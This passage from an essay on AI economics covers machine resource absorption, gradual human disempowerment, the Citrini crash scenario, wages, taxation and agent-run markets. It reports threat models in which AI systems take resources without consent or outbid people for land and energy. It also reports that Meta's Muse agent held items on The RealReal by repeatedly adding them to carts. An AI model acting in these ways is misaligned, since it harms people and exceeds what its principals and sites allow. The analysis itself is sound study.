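*T* is the fixed resource, such as land or energy. *L*ₕ and *L*ₘ are the numbers of people and machines, and *A*ₕ and *A*ₘ measure how productive each person and each machine is. The exponent α (unrelated to von Neumann's growth factor) is the share of output that goes to the resource's owners in a competitive market. If α is 0.3, they receive 30% of output, however productive the machines become.

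If people own the whole resource, machines receive only their upkeep and people receive everything else. Korinek says this could mean either that people own the machines or that the machines are "emancipated but broke". If machines own the resource, people have only their wages, and each person's work becomes worth less as more machines use the same land. At that extreme, machines produce only for machines. Korinek calls the idea that such an economy would fail for lack of human demand a "fallacy".

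As machines become more and more productive, human wages and human numbers both fall towards zero in Korinek's general model, unless at least one of three conditions holds:

- People keep all the property, so machines never receive more than their upkeep.
- Machines have no use for any of the natural resources that go into the things people consume.
- Machines need something that only human labour can produce.

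The second condition looks unlikely to be met for electricity and for land near power lines. The third weakens as machines learn to do more, so the outcome depends mostly on property. The model assumes that machine productivity keeps rising and that populations adjust to the resources they can command. It is a warning about what follows from those assumptions and doesn't include a date.

Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, lists several ways machines might come to control resources. Somebody could give them an endowment, or they could accumulate one by being more productive or more patient than people. They could also take resources without owning them, as a computer virus already does on a small scale when it uses electricity and processing time without the computer owner's consent.

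Korinek's 2019 version tries to measure how much of the American economy machines already absorb, using annualised figures for the second quarter of 2018:

| Spending | Amount | Share of GDP | Korinek's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | $13.9 trillion | 68% | Human absorption |
| Investment | $3.6 trillion | 18% | Machine absorption |
| Government | $3.5 trillion | 17% | Shared absorption |

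The shares add up to more than 100% because the United States imported more than it exported. Korinek considers the 18% far too low, because companies record most of their spending on running such systems as operating costs. As a measure of final use, however, it is much too high, because investment in the national accounts includes family houses and bakery ovens, which ultimately serve people.

### Richer and less important

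Suppose a better measure existed, and it found that production with machines as its final users made up 5% of output. Suppose too that this part grew 20% a year while production for people grew 3%. The two are equal when

95 × 1.03^*t* = 5 × 1.2^*t*

which gives *t* = ln 19 ÷ ln(1.2 ÷ 1.03), or about 19.3 years. Starting from a total output of 100:

| Year | Output for people | Output for machines | Machines' share |
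|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5 | 5% |
| 10 | 128 | 31 | 20% |
| 19.3 | 168 | 168 | 50% |
| 30 | 231 | 1,187 | 84% |

When machines' share reaches half, output for people has risen about 77%. Overall economic growth has risen from just under 4% a year to 11.5%, so news reports would probably describe a boom. The timing depends heavily on how fast output for machines grows. If it grew 10% a year instead of 20%, machines would take about 45 years to reach half.

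*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this sort of outcome relative disempowerment. People still have a good deal of wealth and may keep getting richer, but they lose influence over what the economy does. The paper counts this as an enormous loss even if living standards never fall, because people could no longer direct most of the world's resources to purposes they chose.

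The table alone doesn't establish that loss. If people owned the machines and could switch them to making houses, putting 84% of output into expansion would be an extreme rate of saving. People are disempowered when they can't redirect the machines, either because AI systems own the resources or because the human owners no longer make the decisions. The totals also don't show how output for people is divided among them, so it could rise 77% while many people got nothing.

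Absolute disempowerment is worse, because people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. Kulveit and colleagues describe several ways it could happen, including competition with AI systems for scarce resources such as land, energy and raw materials.

The same example can show how one turns into the other. Suppose each unit of output takes one unit of energy, whoever it is for, and the energy supply starts at 100 and grows 5% a year. For eleven years there is enough for everyone. In year 12, total demand passes supply. If the machines' side always outbids people from then on, people get what is left:

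| Year | Energy supply | Taken for machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| 12 | 180 | 45 | 135 |
| 19 | 253 | 160 | 93 |
| 22 | 293 | 276 | 17 |

In year 19, people have slightly less than they started with, although they would have been about 75% better off without the energy limit. By year 22 they have less than a fifth of what they started with, and in year 23 machines would take everything.

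Real markets are unlikely to follow this example exactly. Expensive energy would slow the machines' growth and encourage people to build power stations, and machines would become more efficient. If machines needed 10% less energy per unit of output each year, the shortage would arrive after about a century instead of 12 years. Governments could also reserve some land and energy for people, as Korinek suggests. The example mainly shows that living standards can rise for a long time and then fall suddenly.

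*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which robots become legal persons, join the workforce and end up as the main producers and consumers. In more and more regions, covering farmland with solar panels pays better than growing crops, and most of the people who remain starve. The paper presents this outcome as avoidable. The scenario depends on the robots' legal rights at least as much as on their abilities, since robots without property couldn't bid for farmland.

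Kulveit and colleagues also describe how companies could stop maintaining the supply chains that people depend on because other customers pay more. Food and housing could become very expensive while entertainment in virtual worlds stayed cheap, since it would need little besides computing. De Martino and colleagues report a similar result for von Neumann economies made of random processes. When there are many more processes than goods, the fastest-growing economy uses few of the processes and recycles nearly everything, leaving very little to consume. A random network is only a loose guide to a real economy, but this result suggests that the fastest growth leaves little room for making things that don't feed back into production.

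### The Citrini scenario

On 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay in the form of a memo from June 2028. Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, wrote it with the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah. Brady (2026) describes its subject as AI that turns out to be "fantastic for profits and disastrous for demand".

In the essay, AI improves and companies lay off office workers. The workers spend less, which reduces companies' profits, so they buy more AI to cut costs. Unemployment could reach 10%, according to Oninvest's *A new wave of soft-apocalypse and fears over duties* (2026). Loan defaults spread, the mortgage market collapses, and by the summer of 2028 the S&P 500 index of American shares has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak. Citrini calls this economy's output "Ghost GDP". Hybrid Horizons' *The 2028 Global Intelligence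 Dividend* (2026) explains the term as output that appears in the national accounts but doesn't circulate through the people who used to earn it.

On the Monday, the S&P 500 fell more than 1% and the Dow Jones index fell 1.7%. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) lists falls of more than 9% at the software companies Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler, and of 13% at IBM, whose shares had their worst day since 2000. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests this may have been the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

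The essay was only part of the reason for the falls. Investors were also worried about American tariffs that day, and Oninvest links IBM's fall to new features in Anthropic's coding product. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the essay calls its contents a "scenario, not a prediction". The falls show that investors found the scenario frightening, which is weak evidence that it is likely.

The trading firm Citadel Securities replied within days. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the firm's view that the real crisis was ignorance of macroeconomic fundamentals. One such fundamental is a problem for Ghost GDP. National accounts measure the same output both as what people and companies earned from it and as what somebody spent on it. Output that nobody buys counts as investment in inventory, but companies soon stop adding to inventory they can't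 sell. If GDP keeps growing while households spend less, somebody else must be spending more.

Based on Korinek's 2018 figures, a 10% fall in consumption would reduce GDP by 6.8%, and investment would have to rise by about 38% to make up for it. The companies in Citrini's scenario do invest more in AI, but only to save on wages, so they probably would not spend enough to replace the lost consumption.

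Fornaro and Wolf have a model that makes the condition exact. Workers spend everything they earn, owners spend some and invest some, and AI raises the share of income that goes to capital. Since workers' spending always equals their income, the spending of owners has to match the rest:

output = (owners' consumption + investment) ÷ capital's share of income

Suppose capital's share goes from 40% to 50%:

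| Capital's share | Owners' consumption and investment | Output | Workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| 50% | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 50% | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 50% | 60 | 120 | 60 |

The second row illustrates the missing-buyers objection. Owners spend as much as before, yet output falls by a fifth and workers lose a third of their income. Each company gains by automating but ignores that its former workers were other companies' customers. In Fornaro and Wolf's full model, poor sales also discourage investment, which would deepen the slump.

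The outcome in the last row depends on someone raising spending. In the model, a central bank can do this by keeping interest rates low enough for full employment. Companies invest heavily to use the new technology, and later the extra output more than makes up for workers' smaller share. Fornaro and Wolf see two difficulties. At first, automation raises inflation, because real wages have to fall and employers rarely cut nominal wages, so prices rise instead. Later, weak spending by workers may require interest rates below zero, which a central bank can't easily deliver. Employment subsidies or lower labour taxes would help with both.

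Fornaro and Wolf say they aren't predicting a slump. Their work shows that Citrini's spiral is coherent if governments and central banks do nothing, which is a large assumption. It also distinguishes Citrini's fear from Alexander's. Citrini describes an economy that breaks down because nobody replaces the human buyers, while Alexander fears a machine economy in which AI buyers successfully replace them.

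### What the data centres are for

Investment can keep an economy growing while households buy less, so spending on data centres is one place to look for that replacement. Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* says technology companies spent $20 billion on server farms in 2018, and quotes Korinek describing such resources as devoted to the advancement of artificially intelligent agents. The $20 billion was about 0.1% of American GDP, so spending would have had to be roughly fifty times as high to reach the 5% in the example above.

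Epoch AI estimates that the raw capacity of AI chips has since grown 2.6-fold in a single year, much faster than the 20% in the example. If building data centres counted as production for machines, the machine economy would already be developing quickly.

A data centre is an input, like a bakery's oven, and its final use depends on what the computing is used for. A law firm might pay for a model to check the contract on a house that a family will live in. A supermarket might use an agent to plan deliveries of food that its customers will eat. The paying users are people and firms, and the firms are mostly trying to sell something to people, directly or through other firms. Electricians, engineers and chip workers also earn wages from the construction, which they spend on ordinary goods and services.

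Korinek gets a different answer by counting technology companies such as Google and Facebook as early artificially intelligent agents. The Darden School of Business reports that, on that basis, Korinek estimated double-digit growth for the machines' economy over the previous decade, while the human economy almost stagnated. These companies absorb huge resources, and their shareholders have limited control over them. But people own the shares, and the advertisers who provide much of the revenue are paying to reach human customers.

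The hardest case is the computing that AI companies use to develop more AI. Each model helps write the code for its successor, much like using steel to build robots that make steel. The companies can keep funding this work because they have paying customers and investors expect many more. Similarly, a seed company grows some seed to produce more seed, but the purpose is still food.

A collapse in demand for AI from people and ordinary firms would be a good test of whether data centres are being built for them or for AI systems. If construction also stopped, the data centres had been for people and firms, and the unused ones would be a bad investment, as in any bubble. In a machine economy, construction would continue because AI systems with their own income would be buying computing for their own purposes. There is no sign yet of such AI customers on a scale that could pay for a data centre.

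Power use is even less informative about whom production serves. An electricity meter records the same kilowatt-hour whether a model is helping a child with homework or working for an AI system that owns its own money. Power use can still give early warning of competition for resources, which can begin before machines become final users. If data centres push up the local price of electricity, a poor household has to cut back because other people are using more AI.

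## What would happen to income from work

Forecasts of higher wages and of a collapse in the labour share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work, can both be right. Suppose a country produces 100 and pays its workers 60. If it later produces 300 and pays them 90, wages have risen by half, but the labour share has fallen from 60% to 30%.

The wage level affects what workers can buy, while the labour share affects how much of the economy's output goes to people who have only their time to sell, and what a government can tax. In a machine economy the labour share would almost certainly be tiny, but wages are much harder to predict.

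### When computing can do every job

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, models an economy in which people still earn wages but labour's share of total income falls towards zero. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning that enough computing can do any useful work, with machines attached if the work is physical. He also assumes that the supply of computing keeps growing without limit.

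People and computers can then replace each other in any task at some rate:

amount done = *L* + *Q* ÷ *c*

*L* is human labour, *Q* is the computing spent on the task, and *c* is the computing needed to match one unit of human labour. Therapy might have a very high *c*, because a program would need enormous resources to make up for not being a person. Automating it would then be expensive but still possible.

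Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Output can't keep rising unless the amount of bottleneck work keeps growing or its price climbs without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, feeding people and doing science. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics.

People can't keep a bottleneck to themselves. If only humans could run power stations while computing multiplied everything else, electricity would become so valuable that somebody would spend the computing to automate the stations. In the long run computers do some of every kind of bottleneck work, though people may work alongside them. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

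*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

*Y* is output and *Q* is now all the computing in the economy. *H* is all human work, measured by the computing it would take to replace it, and *A* is the output that one more unit of computing adds. People and computers used to multiply each other's output because neither could produce much alone, but now their contributions are added together.

A worker's pay follows from the same equation:

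wage = *A* × *c*

Here *c* is the value for the most computing-heavy work the person can do. The wage stays above zero because a person's work frees up computing for other uses. People who do supplementary work that nobody has automated earn less than this, because at a higher wage automating it would be profitable.

Workers' share of income is *H* ÷ (*Q* + *H*), which shrinks as computing grows. With *A* = 1 and *H* = 100:

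| Computing | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 300 | 400 | 100 | 25% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

The labour share could fall quickly. Restrepo cites a 2023 estimate of 10²¹ operations a second for all the world's computers, and estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain. If computing power grew 2.6-fold a year, the rate that Epoch AI found for AI chips, computers would match 8 billion brains in 12 to 17 years. The labour share could then be at most a half, and five years later it would be below 1%. The 12-to-17-year estimate means little, because a brain's raw speed is a poor guide to how much computing a person's job requires, but the five-year fall depends only on the growth rate.

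### Whether wages have a floor

Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't end up poorer than they were before AGI, because they could set up a zone without AI and produce there what they used to produce. If they earned less than that outside the zone, moving them into it would raise total output, so in a competitive market they would already have moved.

The argument covers workers' total pay, so pay in any one trade can still fall sharply. It also assumes that the zone doesn't have to compete with the AI economy for resources such as land or energy, and Restrepo concedes that it fails otherwise. In Korinek's model, which includes a scarce natural resource, human wages can fall towards zero. Restrepo replies that the total income from wages and scarce resources would still rise, and that people own those resources. But the gains could go to landlords while their tenants' wages fall.

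Wages rise more if AI also does research. Technology then grows at the growth rate of computing divided by β, which measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Better technology raises the value of everybody's work, so Restrepo's equations imply that wages grow at the same rate as technology. If computing grew 20% a year and β were 2, wages would rise 10% a year and output 30%, so workers would quickly get richer while their share of income fell toward zero.

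The path of wages would also depend on what was holding automation back. If AI could already do many jobs but computing was scarce, firms would automate gradually and total wages would rise throughout. If computing was plentiful and firms were waiting for better software, each breakthrough would automate one occupation all at once. The last people able to do a bottleneck job would earn a large premium, then lose it suddenly when software could do the work.

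### The price of a replacement

Under Restrepo's wage formula, the pay for a job that AI can already do is limited by the cost of having AI do it. If AI needs 2.5 hours on a chip that rents for $2 an hour to match one hour of a person's work, that hour of work costs $5. For an identical job of 2,000 hours a year, an employer would have no reason to pay a person more than 2,000 × $5 = $10,000 a year.

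| What changes | Chip-hours per hour of work | Rent per chip-hour | Cap on yearly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2.5 | $2 | $10,000 |
| Better software halves the computing needed | 1.25 | $2 | $5,000 |
| Computing becomes scarce and its rent triples | 2.5 | $6 | $30,000 |
| Both | 1.25 | $6 | $15,000 |

Computing has become scarcer. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell in June 2026, he pointed out that an H100, an Nvidia chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though much better chips had come out since. He attributed this to smarter models making each hour of computing worth more. But the price customers pay for a given level of AI performance, which already includes chip rental, has still fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the $10,000 cap would fall to $769 after a year.

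The cap applies only to identical work. A company may pay a lawyer far more than the AI price because it wants someone to be responsible if the contract is wrong. Pay can also be lower than the cap. If fitting a slow human into a fast automated process costs $3,000 a year, the most the company would pay the person falls from $10,000 to $7,000. Where the minimum wage is above $5 an hour, the company would give the job to the AI.

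How well people would live under a low dollar cap would also depend on prices. Cheap AI should make many products cheaper, and $10,000 buys twice as much if prices halve. Housing might not get cheaper, though, particularly if data centres and solar farms compete for the land.

### Work that people want from other people

Some buyers will pay extra because a person did the work. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector. It includes performers and craftspeople, as well as teachers, nurses, therapists and waiters when human attention is part of what the customer is buying. A doctor could leave the paperwork and even the diagnosis to software and still earn a living by sitting with patients.

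Imas expects this sector to grow as automation makes people richer. Farming employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today, because people with enough food spent their extra income on other things. According to research Imas cites, rising incomes explain more than three-quarters of such shifts and changing prices explain the rest. American households in the top fifth by income spend 4.3 times as much as those in the bottom fifth, and the gap is wider for restaurants, entertainment and education.

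The spending figures are weaker evidence than they look. Rich families pay for teachers and waiters today partly because no machine does those jobs well, so their spending doesn't show how much they would pay for a human if a machine could. Experiments can separate a preference for human work from a lack of good machines. Imas and Graelin Mandel had people bid for art prints, and found that being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print but 21% to an AI-made one. The result suggests that buyers see AI work as endlessly reproducible. But bids for art prints are limited evidence about nurses' wages, and Imas told Patel that economists lack data on what people would pay to keep a human involved.

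Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, set out both sides of the question in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). The essay begins with a person who gets satisfaction from machine-made goods *K* and human services *L*:

satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*))

Machine-made goods can provide ten times as much satisfaction as human services, so this person hardly seems devoted to human company. But each extra machine-made good adds less than the one before, and there are only so many people to provide services. If *L* stays at 1 and prices reflect what one more unit is worth to the buyer, spending shifts like this:

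| Machine-made goods, *K* | Share of spending on human services |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

A mild taste for human work could therefore keep the labour share high. Trammell still thinks it probably won't, mainly because the formula assumes that the list of things machines can make stays fixed. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would tire of horses, cheese and yurts and spend everything on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of American GDP, and wages in the sector come to less than 0.6%. Imas has a broader group in mind, which includes nurses and teachers.

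The audience's time is another limit. Most people would not sit through most films, however cheap the tickets. If machines offered far better ways to spend an evening, human performers could lose their audience even if they worked for nothing.

Imas and Trammell both cite Joachim Hubmer's study of American spending. Hubmer found that richer people spend a larger part of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, which supports Imas. But in support of Trammell, he also found that the labour share still fell, because technology kept creating new uses for capital. Imas claims only that the relational sector should keep the labour share well above zero, though it may shrink.

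### If the customers live on capital

In a largely automated economy, most of the money for human services would have to come from people who own capital. That is possible, since a shareholder can hire a tutor as easily as a salaried engineer can. The size of the market for these services would depend on how much owners spend and what they like to buy.

Suppose workers spend all their wages, owners save a share *s* of their profits, and everybody devotes a share *h* of their spending to human work. Machines supply everything else, including all new investment. Then

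labour share = *h*(1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *hs*)

| Share of spending on human work | Owners save nothing | Owners save 80% | Owners save 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 17% | 5% |
| 80% | 80% | 44% | 17% |

Even if half of all consumer spending goes to human work, the labour share is only 5% when owners reinvest nearly everything. But if the economy had grown 20-fold, that 5% would equal all of today's output, so workers could be very well paid.

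The argument is therefore largely about how much the rich will save. Patel gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who hires martial arts instructors and dancers but keeps most of his wealth in Meta shares. Trammell adds that people who never tire of accumulating wealth will save the most and so end up with most of the capital. Imas thinks few people are like that, because tycoons have usually wanted admiration and spent heavily to get it. Imas also expects returns on capital to fall once it is abundant, and owners to spend more.

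Past fortunes often shrank because heirs squandered them or foundations gave the money away. A few exceptions would be enough for Trammell's argument, particularly if owners live much longer or find a way to make their trusts keep reinvesting. The argument would apply even more strongly to AI systems that owned capital, since they would have no obvious reason to want services performed by humans.

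### People hired by agents

An AI agent can't collect a parcel or check whether a flat has damp walls. It could pay somebody $20 to take photographs of the flat, and until robots can do such errands cheaply, people can charge more than the computing alone would cost. For the worker, this is much like any other job through an app. The agent picks the worker, but the money belongs to the person or company the agent acts for, who also gets the photographs.

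As with agent registrations, the number of sign-ups is poor evidence of demand. Completed, paid jobs for many unrelated principals would be much better evidence. But a job adds no new income if the principal would have hired someone through an ordinary app anyway.

The x402 records show little sign of a new source of wages. The sellers that Levine names offer software services. Hodge's higher estimate of agents' spending is $1.9 million over 16 months, enough to employ fewer than 30 people for that period at $50,000 a year, even if all of it went to wages. Agents may also pay people by card or bank transfer, and those payments would not appear in the x402 records.

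### Wages and jobs so far

Workers receive roughly 60% of income, according to Patel, and economists disagree about whether that share has been falling. Hubmer finds a decline in the United States, while Imas cites a paper in which the decline disappears when the accounting rules are held constant. Because economists disagree about the past few decades, a drop of one or two percentage points in the next few years would be very hard to attribute to AI.

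Even the most automated industries depend on workers. Trammell told Patel that capital's share of the value of American computers and electronics has held steady at around 50%, counting the labour that went into the parts and machines. A product made with no labour anywhere in its supply chain would be new.

In June 2026, Imas saw no general loss of jobs. The employment rate for prime-age Americans was the highest since 2000. He said "you really have to squint" to see any effect in the Yale Budget Lab's analysis of AI and employment. Hiring of junior software developers was growing more slowly, while demand for senior ones had, if anything, risen.

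Total employment can be a poor guide to how much work AI has taken over. If AI does nine-tenths of a job and one person can then serve ten times as many customers, the number of jobs stays the same only if demand also rises tenfold. Demand for software may well grow that much, but demand for insulin won't. Layoff announcements are an even worse guide, because a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or make cuts to avoid looking behind the times.

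Workers can also lose income without becoming unemployed. Imas gives the example of American telephone operators, who lost their jobs to automation between 1920 and 1940. Most found other work, but it tended to pay less, so unemployment figures would have left out much of their loss.

Jobs that the economy doesn't need for growth aren't safe from automation either. Restrepo gives customer support as a possible example of such work, which he calls supplementary. Firms will still automate it whenever software is cheaper than the staff.

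### Living without wages

Whether a country can compensate people who lose work depends on how much automation saves. If AI does a $50,000 job for $5,000, the saving is $45,000, enough to replace most of the lost wage. If it does the job for $48,000, the worker still loses the full wage, but the saving is only $2,000. Trammell thinks the second case would be rare, because AI good enough to replace many workers should also make the economy grow quickly.

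The main ways to pay people without employing them differ in how soon they would help:

| Source of income | When it would help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shares that people own | Slowly, as the investments grow | People may own the wrong companies |
| A public investment fund | Slowly, unless it is already large | The government may buy late and pay too much |
| A basic income or negative income tax | As soon as payments start | It needs tax revenue, and a later government can cut it |
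| Windfall clauses | Only if a company makes exceptional profits | Companies have to volunteer |

A basic income pays everyone the same amount. A negative income tax guarantees a minimum and withdraws part of it as people earn. With a minimum of $12,000 and a withdrawal rate of 50%, someone earning the $10,000 wage from the earlier example would end up with $17,000. Imas worries about the political position of people who depend on such a payment and prefers to give them capital, a policy known as universal basic capital.

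Living on investment income would take a lot of capital. At a 5% return, each person would need $600,000 to receive $30,000 a year. At the 20% return that might be possible in a fast-growing AI economy, each would need $150,000. Most American families' wealth is in their homes, which have little to do with making AI.

A government that gives everyone shares must also choose which ones. If it picks today's leading AI company and an unknown robotics firm ends up with the profits, the plan fails. Trammell proposes buying a little of everything. Excluding the smallest firms, private companies account for well under 20% of the total value of American firms, so an ordinary index fund already covers most of the market.

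A public fund could hold the shares instead and pay everyone a dividend. Restrepo suggests treating computing in a similar way, as a public resource like land whose returns are shared out. The case for setting up the fund early is that it works as insurance. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) argue in *Public finance in the age of AI* that it would give people a claim on AI profits without anyone having to predict their size. If AI falls short of expectations, workers still have their wages.

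### What a government could tax

Rich countries raise much of their revenue from wages. Korinek and Lockwood show that the most a tax on wages can raise, as a share of output, is

λ ÷ (1 + ελ)

where λ is the labour share and ε measures how far people cut back their work when the tax rises. With ε at 0.5 and a labour share of 60%, the limit is 46% of output. American taxes of all kinds come to about 25%. If the labour share fell below roughly 29%, no tax on wages could raise that much, even at a rate of 87.5%. In a much larger economy a smaller percentage might still be plenty of money, but governments would probably want to spend more on people without work.

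Korinek and Lockwood would rely mostly on consumption taxes while people are still the main consumers. These taxes reach money from any source, including existing fortunes, without discouraging saving. Raising revenue equal to 25% of American output would take a rate of about 37.5%, because consumption is about two-thirds of output. If the rate were much higher, people would try to avoid the tax by buying on the black market or doing more for themselves at home.

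The same reasoning applies to taxes on AI. Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing AI services when people buy them for their own use, and exempting business use. In the chain of ten agents, a 10% tax on the final sale of the $1.00 report raises 10 cents. A 10% tax on every sale in the chain raises 55 cents, but a single firm could cut the tax to 10 cents by doing all ten steps itself. Taxes on robots or data centres would discourage firms from building them, so Korinek and Lockwood mostly save such taxes for later.

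In the later stage, a machine economy, AI systems or a few owners who already have all they want reinvest most of what they produce. If human consumption fell to 20% of output, raising revenue equal to 25% of output by taxing that consumption would require a tax rate of 125%. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the AI systems' capital directly, a problem they compare to harvesting a growing tree. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate on this capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%.

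The result is sensitive to what people want. Korinek and Lockwood give another example, with capital growing 20% a year before tax and people less willing to wait for a richer future, in which the best rate is about 11%. Starting with capital of 1,000, the two rates work out like this:

| Tax rate | First year's revenue | Growth of capital after tax |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 48 | 15.2% a year |
| 11% | 132 | 6.8% a year |

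The lower rate brings in less for 14 years and more in every year after that. At either rate, the revenue depends on a government still being able to make the owners of the capital pay.

When a firm earns more than it needed to make an investment worthwhile, because it has a monopoly or holds scarce land or radio spectrum, the government can tax away much of the excess without discouraging the investment. But this excess is hard to tell apart from the reward for a risky bet that paid off. Imas doubts that land taxes could fund large transfers, since land now gets much of its value from being close to other people.

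A country without AI companies or data centres would have little of this to tax. If a call centre in Manila closed because its American clients had switched to a chatbot, workers in the Philippines would lose their wages while the profits went to the United States. Trammell suggests that such countries start buying shares in the AI supply chain now, through a public fund or by subsidising their citizens' purchases. Imas sees a cheaper alternative if freely available models stay only months behind the best ones, because firms everywhere could then use AI without giving most of the gains to its developers.

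## Who could still buy, sell and borrow

People could have a good income from shares or a government payment and still struggle to spend it if sellers had arranged their business around AI agents. This could happen without a ban on human customers, because software may be easier to sell to than people, who read slowly, phone with questions and need sleep.

### Losing access without a ban

A woman without an agent who wants to rent a van on Saturday might never see the best offer if it exists only in a form meant for software. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, think agent-only storefronts may spread because they would be fast and let sellers tailor information to each agent. They also expect websites to give agents separate data feeds, because agents will request far more pages than people do and websites pay for the traffic. Buyers' agents could also miss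 small sellers. A man who rents out two vans and takes bookings by telephone would lose customers whose agents check only the feeds.

Even if she sees the offer, the price may change before she can accept it. The sample payment in x402 gives the buyer 60 seconds. If the van's price also lasts 60 seconds and she needs four minutes to read the terms and find her driving licence, she will face a new price every time she is ready to pay.

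When only one van is left, speed matters more than price. A seller could answer agents within a second and leave a human buyer's message until morning. Sometimes agents can get ahead without the seller choosing to favour them. In October 2026, The Verge found that Muse, Meta's AI assistant, could hold items on the second-hand fashion site The RealReal by repeatedly adding them to a user's cart. Apetrei (2026) notes in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse* that retail sites mostly assume human shoppers with human limitations. The RealReal updated its defences against bots after the report.

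The last obstacle is a minimum volume. The rental company might charge $30 a day instead of $60 to anybody who commits to 500 days a year. No household needs 500 days, but a company that runs agents for 10,000 households could reach the minimum within a month. This obstacle is the least convincing of the four, because minimum orders usually exist to cover the cost of dealing with each customer, and automation should lower that cost. Minimums would make more sense if people cost more to serve than agents because they phone and complain.

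An AI agent of her own would solve most of these problems. Not having one might be like not having a smartphone in a town where drivers pay for parking through an app. The remaining questions are whether everyone can get an agent, whether sellers will deal with it, and how well it bargains.

### For now, agents are the ones shut out

Banks open accounts for people and organisations, and they have to establish who each customer is. An AI agent has no passport or company registration, and a bank can't sue it. An agent therefore can't open an account without a person or organisation behind it, and the accounts that Catena offers to agents depend on such backing. People can still open bank accounts without using an agent.

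In August 2026, a US federal appeals court treated a shopping agent in a similar way, describing it as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). The ruling concerned computer crime law and settled nothing about banking, but here too the agent could act only as somebody's tool.

Websites have a harder job than banks, because an agent can pass for a human visitor. Requiring a login helps only a little, since a person can log in and then hand over to an agent. A stricter method is proof of personhood, which shows that each account belongs to a different human. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of the World Foundation, which scans people's irises for this purpose. Proof of personhood would stop one operator from posing as thousands of customers, but only if nearly everybody signed up.

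These checks could also exclude people. Somebody who refuses an iris scan or has no identity papers would look the same to the website as a fake account. Lists of approved agents, like the ones Visa and Mastercard keep, carry a similar risk. An agent from a large technology company would probably get onto every list, while one that a small firm built for itself might not.

### What agents save, and who gets the saving

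The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that using a market has its own costs, because buyers and sellers have to find out prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that the other side keeps to them. These costs help explain why companies exist, since a firm with employees doesn't have to negotiate every task afresh. Shahidi and colleagues argue that AI agents could lower these costs enough to change how firms and markets are organized, which is the "Coasean singularity" of their title.

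The saving on search alone can be large. Suppose insurers would quote a man anything between $400 and $600 for the same policy, with every price in that range equally likely. If he collects *n* quotes, the lowest will on average be

400 + 200 ÷ (*n* + 1)

Each quote takes $10 worth of his time, so he does best to stop after three or four. An agent that can get quotes for a cent each has reason to get many more.

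| | By hand | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of each quote | $10 | 1 cent |
| Quotes collected | 3 | 100 |
| Average lowest price | $450 | $402 |
| Price plus cost of searching | $480 | $403 |

Bargaining changes too, because an agent can wait as long as it needs to. Shahidi and colleagues imagine one that starts negotiating in January 2026 for a summer 2027 rental. Agents could also help by reading contracts properly. Many people choose a phone plan that doesn't suit how they use their phone, and the companies profit from this. An agent could also help a jobseeker who wants to know about maternity leave but is afraid to ask. If both sides agreed that their agents would routinely ask every lawful question, the question would reveal nothing about her.

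All this would help people who are at a disadvantage now, such as somebody who buys a house once a decade and faces professionals who do it every week.

Shahidi and colleagues also explain why the savings might not last. When applying for a job takes almost no effort, people apply for many more jobs. Many employers already report several times more applications than in earlier years, which makes it harder to pick out the right person. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond with charges or limits. A $5 charge for each application would reduce the number of applications, but it would be hardest on people who have been out of work for months.

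They also warn that sellers could conceal prices to make comparison difficult for agents. Economists once expected the internet to remove most price differences between shops, since anyone could compare them, but the differences survived because sellers found ways to make comparison difficult. An agent that knows exactly what its principal likes can also reveal how much that person would pay, so it may have to withhold some of that information.

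People without agents might still benefit from other people's agents. Suppose a shop sells an item that costs it $95, and 90 of its 100 customers use agents that will buy elsewhere if the price is above $100. If the shop charges everyone $100, it makes $500. If it charges everyone $120, it keeps only the ten customers without agents and makes $250. It therefore charges $100, and those ten get the lower price too.

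A separate entrance for agents removes this protection. The shop can then charge agents $100 and people $120, and make $450 + $250 = $700. The ten customers can still buy, but each pays $20 more than the rest. Competition for those customers might bring the price down again, though less reliably, because they compare the fewest shops.

### Closed platforms or an open web of agents

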